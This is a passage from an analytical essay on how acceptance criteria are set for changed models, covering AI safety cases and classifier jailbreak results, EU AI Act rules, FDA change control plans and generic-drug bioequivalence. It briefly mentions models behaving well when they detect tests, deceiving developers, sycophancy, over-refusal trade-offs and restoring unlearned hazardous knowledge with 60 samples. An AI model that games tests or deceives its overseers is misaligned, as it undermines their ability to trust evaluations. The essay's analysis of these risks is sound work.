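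Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an example of such an argument. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, deliberately flawed training processes, the covered models' own training, and direct tests. In two of the four, it rates the problem as only "somewhat unlikely".

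Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If three checks each miss a dangerous model one time in three, and they fail independently, all three will miss it one time in 27. If they share a weakness, such as being fooled by a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, all three could miss it as often as one time in three. Anthropic lists such test awareness among the limitations of its argument.

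### The closest published figures for a safeguard

No company appears to have published a safety case that relies on fact editing, unlearning or steering. The closest work with figures for both blocked misuse and wrongly refused requests is Anthropic's research on classifiers. These are separate models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested them on 10,000 artificially generated attempts to get weapons-related answers from a Claude model.

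| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Extra refusals of ordinary requests | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The increase would mean about 3,800 more refusals per million ordinary conversations. Sharma and colleagues didn't find it statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show it is negligible. An earlier version had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The team therefore faced the same trade-off as an editor choosing lambda.

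The paper does not derive a limit for either kind of error. Anthropic explained in its 2025 policy that a principled pass mark for such tests is difficult to set because it would depend on factors such as how well the company monitors its service and how quickly it can respond to a successful attack. A 4.4% success rate might be tolerable if staff catch an attacker after a few attempts, but far too high if an attacker can try a thousand times unnoticed.

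In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", so the performance of its old safeguards is now the standard for new ones. This prevents a decline, but it assumes that the first version was good enough.

Anthropic also takes many of the measurements itself. In February 2026 it set a goal of using its own methods to find as many weaknesses in its classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October. The bounties gave the goal an external benchmark, but Anthropic judged the result.

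OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes on-site assessments of its models and safeguards by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors can check whether OpenAI measured properly, but OpenAI's leaders still decide what result is acceptable.

### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

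*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a firmer basis for capability thresholds. A company would first state how much risk it will accept. For instance, it might require that its model not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a fixed number of percentage points. The company would then work out which capabilities would push the risk over that limit, and test for those.

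A simplified version shows the steps. Let n be the number of groups that attempt an attack each year, H the number of deaths if one succeeds, and Δp the rise in each group's chance of success because of the model. If L is the largest acceptable number of extra expected deaths per year, then

$$n \times \Delta p \times H \le L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta p \le \frac{L}{nH}$$

In an invented example with ten attempted attacks a year, 1,000 deaths per successful attack and a limit of one extra expected death a year, the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points. The company would still have to find the test score that corresponds to this rise, perhaps by comparing how people perform with and without the model on harmless versions of the same tasks.

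The usual objection is that nobody knows the inputs well enough. If there are one to 100 attempts a year and 100 to 100,000 deaths per attack, the permitted rise could be anywhere from 0.00001 to 1 percentage point. A company could defend almost any capability threshold by choosing convenient estimates. No realistic experiment could detect a rise near the low end of the permitted range.

Koessler and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and for now base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test. They also argue that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that skips the risk calculation still faces the uncertainty, because any capability threshold implies some view of how likely and how harmful an attack would be. If the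 company publishes its estimates, other people can dispute them, and readers could see from a range of 100,000 to one how little confidence to place in the threshold.

A company can avoid some of these estimates by comparing risk with a baseline, but the baseline may change. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, criticised an early Anthropic proposal that the risk of misuse with AI should roughly equal the risk without it. The risk without AI is uncertain and can change from year to year. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly addressed this by comparing its models with what people could do using the online resources of 2023. Because the date is fixed, each new model doesn't raise the baseline for the next.

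### The critique from safety engineers

AI companies borrowed the idea of a safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues for returning to the methods that safety engineers developed there, which don't depend on any particular technology. Its example of what it calls an "alignment safety case" combines an argument with a risk assessment and covers two hazardous events: a model that helps with weapons, and a model that deceives its developers about its aims.

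Unlearning researchers usually ask whether a model retains certain knowledge. A developer who starts from hazardous events, as a safety engineer would, also has to ask who might use the model, what else would have to go wrong before anyone was hurt, and which people or systems could prevent the harm. Safety engineering also covers human factors and organisational culture. These would have been relevant to the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI launched although some of its own testers had doubts.

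OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

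Developers of new AI models lack the kind of failure records an engineer can use to assess a new valve, which cover thousands of similar valves. This is less of a problem for surgical edits, because the developer can compare the edited model with the version people have been using, and the list of likely hazards is shorter than for a new model. A small edit would therefore be a good place to attempt a full safety case.

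### What European law asks of a company

The EU's AI Act gives companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" an extra duty to assess and reduce that risk. Systemic risks are those that could affect the whole European market or society at large. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but it doesn't set a level of acceptable risk.

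The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the relevant measure, a company must set clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk it has identified. It must also explain how these thresholds guide its decisions, justify why the approach ensures safety, and add safety margins in case its estimates are wrong or its safeguards fail. The company still chooses the thresholds, but it must justify them to the regulator. The unexplained thresholds in the 2025 frameworks did not meet that standard.

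OpenAI responded with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices meet Californian and European rules and depends on the computing thresholds in those laws. When announcing it in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of how it manages severe risks. Readers now have to consult both documents to learn what OpenAI counts as acceptable.

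The Code covers more kinds of changes to models than the companies' own frameworks do. A company must update its report on a model if it has reason to believe that a change has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. The change can be to the model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) or the tools it can use. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish the new assessment before it releases the changed model. An edit that weakened a model's refusals without changing its abilities could therefore require a new assessment under the Code but not under the company's framework. The company itself first judges whether the edit's effect is material.

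The Code allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant capability benchmarks must be no higher than the assessed model's, within a negligible margin of error. This resembles an equivalence test, although the Code gives no figure for "negligible".

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Before then, a company that chose a weak criterion mainly risked criticism. Under the AI Act the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

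### The one-third rule

These duties fall on a model's provider, usually the company that trained it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, anyone else who modifies the model also becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Changes by the original provider count as part of the same model's life, so the provider remains responsible for them however small they are.

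A common estimate puts the number of operations in training at six times the number of weights (N) times the number of tokens processed (D):

$$C \approx 6ND$$

An edit works on the same model, so N cancels out and only the number of tokens matters. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the limit is equivalent to 5 trillion. The first three rows below use assumed numbers of tokens, and the last uses the retraining budget from O'Brien and colleagues' study of filtered models.

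| Change to a Llama 3.1 model | Tokens processed | How far below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on 60 samples of 1,000 tokens | 60,000 | 83 million times |
| Editing one fact | 100,000 | 50 million times |
| An unlearning run | 10 million | 500,000 times |
| Retraining on biology texts | 300 million | 17,000 times |

The real gap is often larger, because many editing methods change only a few layers and steering doesn't train the model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original model took, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. For a model with 8 billion weights, the unlearning run in the table takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about one 70,000th of the lower limit.

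The computing power used to change a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changed. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, 60 samples were enough to restore much of an unlearned model's hazardous knowledge, so someone could remove the main safeguard from an open-weight model while staying tens of millions of times below the compute limit.

The rule makes more sense as a way to decide who carries a provider's duties. Thousands of people fine-tune open models, and few could produce the documents the Act requires from a provider. Developers can also easily estimate computing power in advance, but they can't measure a change in behaviour until the work is finished. Across large training runs, computing power is a reasonable guide to how capable a model will be.

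European law leaves a gap for small changes that outsiders make to models with systemic risk. The Commission could close part of it by asking them to show that the changed model is similarly safe, as the Code already asks of original providers. This would cover someone who removes a safeguard with 60 samples, but a hospital correcting one outdated fact would have to run the same tests.

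## Medical AI devices: acceptance criteria agreed before the model changes

In the United States, the maker of a medical AI device usually can't decide alone whether a changed model is good enough to use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps diagnose or treat disease. By mid-2025 it had authorised more than 1,247 devices that use AI, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. A maker generally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining the model can count as such a change.

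A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get that permission early. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without asking again, as long as it follows the plan.

### The law and the guidance

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, giving the FDA legal authority to approve a maker's plan for future changes to a device. The FDA may approve the plan only if the device is safe and effective without those changes, so a maker can't get a weak device approved by promising to improve it. The agency may also set performance requirements for the changes, but the law sets no numerical thresholds.

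The FDA explained what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which isn't legally binding, and reissued the guidance in August 2025. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), most changes to a plan still require a new submission under the later version. A maker therefore can't quietly loosen a cutoff after an update misses it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include final guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime and draft guidance on generative AI.

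### What a plan fixes in advance

| Part of the plan | What the maker writes |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes, the performance each should reach, and whether software or staff will make them |
| Modification protocol | How staff will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect |

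The acceptance criteria belong in the modification protocol, where the maker also specifies the test data, the measures, the statistical tests and how it will choose the number of patients. Developers must not have used the test data in training, and it should generally come from different hospitals or clinics than the training data. The measures include, for example, sensitivity (the share of people with a disease whom the device identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the device correctly clears). The FDA suggests that makers also explain the clinical considerations behind the criteria and how they will check that a gain in sensitivity doesn't reduce specificity too much.

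If an update misses a criterion, the maker must commit to recording the failure and not releasing the update. The maker may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. If a maker departs from an authorised plan, its device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize the product or seek a court order.

The record of failures matters because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a maker retrains a device 20 times, tests each version on new patients, and every version is just bad enough that it should fail. If the test wrongly passes such a version 5% of the time, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 would pass. The record would show how many attempts came before the pass.

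The maker proposes the measure and the cutoff, runs the tests and judges the results. The FDA can ask for revisions, accept the plan, or authorise the device without the plan. The agency doesn't normally review each update before release. The maker therefore keeps much of the discretion that an AI company has under its own safety framework, but an outside body that can refuse the criteria has to approve them before the maker applies them.

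### A worked example with the numbers left blank

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the model to raise fewer false alarms. The update must reduce false alarms significantly and keep sensitivity within z% of the original device's sensitivity of y%. The FDA gives no values for y or z, and says that a real plan should give specific criteria "whenever possible". The example shows that a good criterion includes a limit on damage as well as a target for improvement, but not how strict the limit should be.

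In another version of the example, retraining unexpectedly enables the monitor to predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this under the plan and needs a new submission, because nobody has agreed how to test predictions. A different example involves software that recommends ventilator settings. Its maker has to judge the updated model against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so that update also needs a new submission, even though the plan listed the change.

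### Fibresolve: a real update with published figures

Fibresolve analyzes chest scans to help doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs, from other lung diseases. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to version 1 when any of these are missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve.

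| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% | Above 30% |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% | Above 80% |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with detailed scans | 55.0% | 57.5% | – |
| Specificity, 137 patients with detailed scans | 82.5% | 84.5% | – |

Version 2 also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, which here meant showing that it was less than 10 percentage points worse on each measure. Across all 300 patients, sensitivity rose by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 9.1) and specificity by 1.4 points (−0.5 to 3.7). Version 2 passed, and would have passed even with a margin of two points. The improvement was small, with three more patients correctly identified and three more correctly cleared, and the data are compatible with no improvement.

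The researchers could rule out a large loss with only 83 IPF patients because they ran both versions on the same scans. The versions disagreed on ten of the 300 patients, and only disagreements add uncertainty to the comparison. If the researchers had tested each version on a separate group of 83, the interval for the change in sensitivity would have run from about −11 to +19 points. Researchers who edit language models can easily use the same design by asking the model identical questions before and after an edit.

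The 10-point margin has a weaker basis. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the maker fixed it in advance and anchored it to the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. The figure presumably comes from the interval for sensitivity among all 300 patients, which starts at 31.0%, exactly 10 points below the estimate of 41.0%. The width of a confidence interval depends on how many patients were in the study, not on how many missed diagnoses are tolerable. With 21 IPF patients instead of 83, the same reasoning would have given a margin of about 18 points, so a smaller test would have been easier to pass, as with the p-value in TOFU.

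If sensitivity fell by the full 10 points, the device would miss about a quarter of the IPF patients whom version 1 identifies. For specificity, the fixed threshold is stricter than the margin, because a 10-point loss would leave the device at 76.6%, below the required 80%.

Even a fixed threshold can be ambiguous. Innolitics, a consultancy that compiles data from FDA documents, lists "surpass 80%" as the original device's criterion for specificity. On detailed scans the device scored 82%, with an interval from 73% to 89%. The FDA noted that specificity was below 80% for some groups of scans but still authorised the device. Readers need to know whether the estimate or the whole interval must exceed 80%, and for which patients.

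Reusing the same 300 patients also has a drawback. Each time developers see results from these patients, they learn something about what works on them, so later versions may perform better on them than on new patients. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this. The problem is probably minor so far, because version 2 was only the first update and its training data didn't include these patients, but it would be more serious by the tenth update.

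Sources differ on when the FDA accepted the plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that it did so as part of the original authorisation. An FDA database record (2025) shows a separate clearance for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", where PCCP is the abbreviation for such a plan, on 7 November 2025, about four months after the application arrived. According to the FDA's clearance letter, the review covered the plan. The date matters because advance agreement on criteria is useful only if it comes before the results.

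### How many plans exist, and what outsiders can see

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reviewed the 168 such devices that the agency authorised in 2024 and found that 28 (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan. Fifteen were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. American companies made 17 of the 28. The share may be low partly because the final guidance on these plans came out only in December of that year.

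It is unclear how many of these plans have public acceptance criteria. The FDA recommends that public summaries include the performance an update must reach, but it lets makers leave out trade secrets. According to Innolitics, the public summary for the 2025 Fibresolve clearance gives no specific acceptance criteria or performance figures. Outsiders know about the 10-point margin because people at the company published it in a paper.

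The public summary for SleepStageML, which identifies stages of sleep, gives more detail about the kinds of change allowed. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that Beacon, which makes SleepStageML, may alter the model, the signal processing before and after it, and the check on signal quality to improve performance. That covers nearly every part of the algorithm. Citeline found less detail about other plans, such as the one for Merit Medical Systems' device for blocking blood vessels.

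Patients and doctors therefore often have to trust that the FDA examined a cutoff they can't see. This is better than a cutoff that only the company has examined, but other researchers can't easily tell whether the agency accepts similar losses for similar devices.

### Ten small losses

Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity of 90%, and each update may lose one percentage point. If s₀ is the original sensitivity, sₖ the sensitivity after k updates and m the permitted loss, the two possible rules are

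$$s_k \ge s_{k-1} - m \quad \text{(against the previous version)}, \qquad s_k \ge s_0 - m \quad \text{(against the original)}$$

The first rule lets losses add up to km.

| Updates | Lowest sensitivity allowed against the previous version | Lowest sensitivity allowed against the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 89% |
| 5 | 85% | 89% |
| 10 | 80% | 89% |

Among 1,000 people with the disease, the original device misses 100. After ten updates that each pass their own test, it could miss 200 under the first rule but only 110 under the second.

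Comparing only with the original has a different weakness. If earlier updates had raised sensitivity to 96%, a bad one could lower it to 89% and still pass, although doctors would be used to a much better device. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which addresses both problems. It also wants makers to test the changes both individually and in combination, and to assess their cumulative effect before the plan takes effect. OpenAI suspects that a combination of changes made GPT-4o sycophantic.

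Many devices reach the market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. Under section 515C, only the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan can serve as a predicate. This prevents a company from comparing its new product with an updated device that the agency never reviewed.

This protection lasts until the next full review. Once the FDA clears an updated version in a new submission, that version can become a predicate. In that review, the agency looks at the device's current performance but doesn't intend to re-examine updates that followed the plan. If each clearance also reset the baseline for testing, the device's performance could drop another point under each successive plan. Nuclear regulators deal with a similar problem by tracking the total risk that a series of changes adds.

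Testing a small margin also takes many patients. Suppose two versions are equally sensitive but disagree on 3.3% of patients with the disease, which is how often the two versions of Fibresolve disagreed overall. The maker would need about 900 patients with the disease for even a 50% chance of showing that the loss in sensitivity was less than one percentage point. The Fibresolve study had 83. A language model developer can write or buy thousands of test questions far more easily than a device maker can find patients with a rare lung disease, so the developer has less excuse for a wide margin.

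### Where the comparison with general-purpose models breaks down

A planned change must keep a device within its intended use. Fibresolve's only intended use is to help diagnose a particular disease, and its makers could check it against surgical tissue for 94.7% of the patients. People use a chatbot to write code, plan meals and ask about symptoms, and much of this has nothing like a tissue sample to check the answers against. The FDA also expects makers to maintain any specification that an update might affect, which is manageable for a device with a few specifications but not for a chatbot.

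Plans also cover only changes that the maker can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that foreseeing changes is often impossible for innovative AI devices. Surgical edits are particularly hard to plan for, since developers often make them in response to a fault that nobody predicted. A company could partly get around this problem by planning for a class of edits. For instance, it might specify that every monthly batch of factual corrections must pass on a hidden set of questions and must not lose more than a fixed amount of accuracy compared with the January model. The plan wouldn't protect against damage outside the hidden questions, but it would prevent staff from moving the cutoff after seeing the results.

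Other regulators are adopting similar plans. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised principles for such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The EU's AI Act already exempts changes to a high-risk system from a new assessment if the provider defined them in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how much detail the provider has to give, so a vague description could exempt almost any update.

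The FDA is looking for a different approach to generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is not guidance. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the FDA proposes setting its expectations by how much a device matters to a patient's care and how independently it acts. It would assess a device's competence somewhat as medical schools assess trainee doctors, first with benchmarks and then in clinical use. This could cover a wider range of tasks than sensitivity and specificity figures do.

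The paper also raises a problem that existing plans don't solve. A medical device may depend on another company's general-purpose model, and that company's edits can change the device even if its maker has done nothing. Katten writes that makers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. The FDA is considering letting the model's developer file technical information directly with it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show its product was safe and effective. A maker could do that after every edit only if the developer announced its edits or kept the old version available.

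## Generic medicines: the 80 to 125 percent rule

The FDA also decides whether a generic medicine is close enough to the brand-name original, and it applies the same numerical rule to most products. Since 1984, US law has let the maker of a generic rely on the clinical trials that showed the original to be safe and effective. The maker must show that the two products are bioequivalent, meaning that the same dose of each delivers about the same amount of the active ingredient into the bloodstream at about the same rate.

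In a typical trial, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the generic and the original on separate occasions, in random order. Staff take a series of blood samples after each dose and plot the drug's concentration over time. The area under the curve measures total exposure to the drug, and the highest point is a rough guide to how fast the body absorbs it. Because every volunteer takes both products, differences between people largely cancel out, as they did when researchers ran both versions of Fibresolve on the same scans.

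### Why "no significant difference" was the wrong test

Two pills with the same active ingredient can behave very differently. In 1967, generic versions of the antibiotic chloramphenicol caused a scandal because they left no trace of the drug in some patients' blood. *Comparing Generic Drug Markets in Europe and the United States* explains that some manufacturers had used a coating that kept the drug from dissolving. By the early 1970s, the FDA wanted a generic's average total exposure, measured as the area under a graph of the drug's concentration in the blood over time, to be within 20% of the original's. BEBAC's *A Short History of Bioequivalence* quotes Jerome Skelly of the FDA recalling that people at first compared these areas by cutting the curves out of paper and weighing them.

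In those years the agency also used an ordinary significance test, and treated a generic as equivalent to the original if the test found no significant difference. *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama and colleagues, 2009), an FDA review of the agency's own approvals, describes how a generic that differed a lot could pass if the measurements were noisy enough to hide the difference, while a nearly identical one could fail if they were very precise. Researchers who count a high p-value on TOFU as successful unlearning rely on the same logic.

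The FDA then added a condition, known as the power approach, that the trial be precise enough to have an estimated 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that this didn't solve the problem. In his example, the largest acceptable difference is 20 units, and a trial of about 12 people finds a difference of 10.

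| Standard error of the measured difference | Power approach | Two one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units | Equivalent | Not shown to be equivalent |
| 2 units | Not equivalent | Equivalent |

With the smaller error, the trial gives much better evidence that the true difference is below 20, yet the product now fails under the power approach. The approach also did a poor job of limiting wrong approvals. For a generic exactly at the limit, the chance of one could reach 6% in a trial of this size and 12% in a trial with about 100 people.

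Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, recommended a procedure that starts from the assumption that the products are not equivalent and makes the company disprove it. The company has to pass two tests, one showing that the generic doesn't deliver too little and the other that it doesn't deliver too much:

$$\frac{d - \theta_1}{s\sqrt{2/n}} \ge t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\theta_2 - d}{s\sqrt{2/n}} \ge t$$

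Here d is the measured difference between the averages, θ₁ and θ₂ are the lower and upper limits, s is the variation within one person from dose to dose, and n is the number of volunteers. The value of t is chosen to give each test at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing a product at its limit. A product can't be both too weak and too strong, so the overall risk of a wrong pass is also at most 5%.

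A generic passes both tests exactly when its 90% confidence interval lies wholly between the limits. The FDA adopted this rule in 1992, according to the short history *Bioequivalence*. Under the current version, in the FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), the interval for the ratio of generic to original should start no lower than 80.00% and end no higher than 125.00%. The law still defines a bioequivalent drug as one that shows no "significant difference" in absorption, wording that resembles the test the agency abandoned.

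### Two trials with opposite verdicts

Suppose two companies test generics of a drug whose absorption varies by 20% within the same person. One company recruits 12 volunteers and the other 200.

| | Small trial | Large trial |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 12 | 200 |
| Measured ratio of generic to original | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 90% confidence interval | 0.78 to 1.04 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| p-value for a difference | 0.22 | 0.01 |
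| Verdict if "no significant difference" is enough | Pass | Fail |
| Verdict under the present rule | Fail | Pass |

The intervals come from the formula above, applied to logarithms. A variation of 20% gives an s of 0.198, so the standard error in the small trial is 0.198 × √(2/12), or 0.081. The logarithm of 0.90 is −0.105. Adding and subtracting 1.81 standard errors gives −0.252 and 0.041, which convert back to ratios of 0.78 and 1.04.

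The generic in the small trial could deliver as much as 22% less than the original. The generic in the large trial almost certainly delivers slightly less, but probably no more than 8% less. If the first company had measured the same ratio in 18 people, its interval would have started just above 0.80 and the generic would have passed.

A larger trial can also let a worse product pass. In a trial of 200 volunteers, a generic with a measured ratio of 0.83 would have an interval of about 0.80 to 0.86 and would pass. The rule therefore protects patients only if differences within the margin are safe.

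### Where the limits came from

The limits look lopsided because the FDA compares ratios. Davit and colleagues explain that one test checks that the generic isn't more than 20% below the original, and the other that the original isn't more than 20% below the generic. One divided by 0.8 is 1.25, so the limits are equally far from zero on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln 0.80 = -0.223, \qquad \ln 1.25 = +0.223$$

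Swapping the two products therefore leaves the verdict unchanged. Logarithms also suit the data, because exposure depends on quantities that multiply or divide one another, and a few people usually have very high values. Specialists took time to agree on using logarithms. The forum post *Confidence Interval* recounts a survey at a 1989 conference in Toronto, where a third of participants would never use them, a third always would, and the rest would decide from the data. The symmetry of the limits is mathematical and doesn't show that 25% too much of a drug is as harmless as 20% too little.

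The 20% figure rests on judgement. Davit and colleagues attribute it to "a decision by FDA medical experts" that, for most drugs, such a difference in blood concentration would not matter clinically. They cite the FDA's own list of approved drugs, not a clinical trial. Schuirmann wrote that the limits were set by experts in medicine and drug absorption, "not by the statistician!" The forum post also repeats what it calls a rumour that Wilfred Westlake, an industry statistician, consulted friends in clinical pharmacology.

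The FDA defended the figure at more length in 1988, after speakers at a public hearing suggested that it was too lax. Citeline's *FDA STANDARD OF 20 ADEQUATE TO ASSURE BIOEQUIVALENCE OF GENERICS* reprints the conclusions of the agency's task force, which argued that the effect of changing a dose by even 50% to 100% is hard to detect in clinical trials. The task force added that doctors rarely adjust doses for body weight or other factors that affect blood levels, so those levels can already vary by much more than 20%.

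This is a reasonable argument that 20% isn't recklessly wide for most drugs, but it would support 15% or 30% just as well. It also partly repeats the old mistake of treating an undetected effect as no effect.

One of the task force's two outside consultants wanted a generic's average total exposure to be within 10% of the original's. The task force thought this might reassure the public but considered it unnecessary, since only about 1% of approved generics would fail such a limit. It also opposed writing the criteria into a formal regulation, partly because bioequivalence is "often a matter of judgment". The 20% figure stayed the same through two changes of statistical method, but the rule became stricter because the whole confidence interval now has to fit within limits that once applied only to the average.

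### What the FDA found in 2,070 studies

Davit and colleagues collected the results of 2,070 studies behind generics that the FDA approved from 1996 to 2007.

| | Total exposure | Peak concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio of generic to original | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average difference, in either direction | 3.56% | 4.35% |
| Studies with a difference under 10% | 97.6% | 91.5% |
| Lowest and highest ratios | 0.86 and 1.16 | 0.83 and 1.18 |

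These figures are evidence against the common complaint that the rule lets generics differ from the original by up to 20% or 25%. Because the whole confidence interval has to fall between 80% and 125%, a generic whose average differs from the original's by more than 12% or 13% usually fails. But the review included only studies that had passed, so it was unlikely to show large differences. Companies didn't have to submit all their failed studies until July 2009.

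Evidence from patients is a better check on the rule. Davit and colleagues cite a study of 49,673 people taking the heart drug metoprolol, which found no difference in serious cardiovascular events between the brand and its generics. They also cite an analysis of 47 studies of cardiovascular drugs in which generics and originals had similar results on nearly all clinical outcomes. But when 975 Israeli patients switched to a generic form of the blood thinner warfarin, some needed higher doses to keep their blood clotting at the same rate.

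The rule has generally worked well for ordinary drugs. That doesn't prove a 20% difference is harmless, because few approved generics differ from the original drug by close to that much. The rule protects patients partly because companies have to aim well inside the limits to be confident of passing. An AI developer who borrowed the 20% but compared only averages would lose that protection.

A newer study, *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence of forty-two, randomly-selected, on-market generic products*, tested generics of 14 drugs and compared each person's exposure on the generic with their exposure on the original. On average, 16% of the individual ratios for total exposure and 32% of those for peak exposure were more than 25% away from equality. For peak exposure to diclofenac, a painkiller, the share was 57%.

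Much of this may have nothing to do with generics, because a person's absorption of the same pill varies from day to day. If it varies by 20%, two doses of an identical product would give a ratio outside that range in about 36% of people. To attribute the differences to generics, researchers would also need to know how much the ratios vary when people take the original twice.

### Tighter and wider limits

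For some drugs, a small dosing error can cause a life-threatening reaction or a serious treatment failure. Regulators say these drugs have a narrow therapeutic index, and they usually accept a difference of only about 10%. *Individualizing therapy* gives the limits as 90% to 111%, where the upper figure is again one divided by the lower. European regulators take a similar view, according to *A Two-Way Proposal for the Determination of Bioequivalence*.

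Other drugs vary so much within the same person that even a perfect copy could easily fail. If a generic truly delivers 95% as much as the original, the company needs about 20 volunteers for an 80% chance of passing when the variation is 20%, and about 100 when it is 50%. For drugs with at least 30% variation, the FDA lets companies use wider limits.

The agency handles both groups by scaling the limits to s, the variation within a person who takes the original more than once. In simplified form, the ratio of generic (T) to original (R) has to satisfy

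$$\left|\ln \frac{T}{R}\right| \le \frac{\ln \Delta}{\sigma_0}\, s$$

The FDA has used a Δ of 1.11 and a σ₀ of 0.10 for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, and a Δ of 1.25 and a σ₀ of 0.25 for highly variable drugs. These values give the following limits.

| Kind of drug | Variation within a person | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow therapeutic index | 5% | 95% to 105% |
| Narrow therapeutic index | 10% | 90% to 111% |
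| Ordinary | Below 30% | 80% to 125% |
| Highly variable | 30% | 77% to 130% |
| Highly variable | 50% | 66% to 152% |

Even under the widest limits, the measured average must lie between 80% and 125%. The trial *Comparative Bioequivalence and Safety Evaluation of Ibuprofen/Phenylephrine Hydrochloride Fixed‐Dose Combination Tablets* followed this rule for the more variable ingredient of a combined painkiller and decongestant.

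Davit and colleagues report that highly variable drugs have already proved safe and effective despite large swings in patients' blood levels. This is a better reason to make the test easier than companies' struggle to pass it, which would be a poor reason by itself. The adjustments still rely on round numbers such as 10% and 30%, but they base the size of the margin on how much harm a difference could do.

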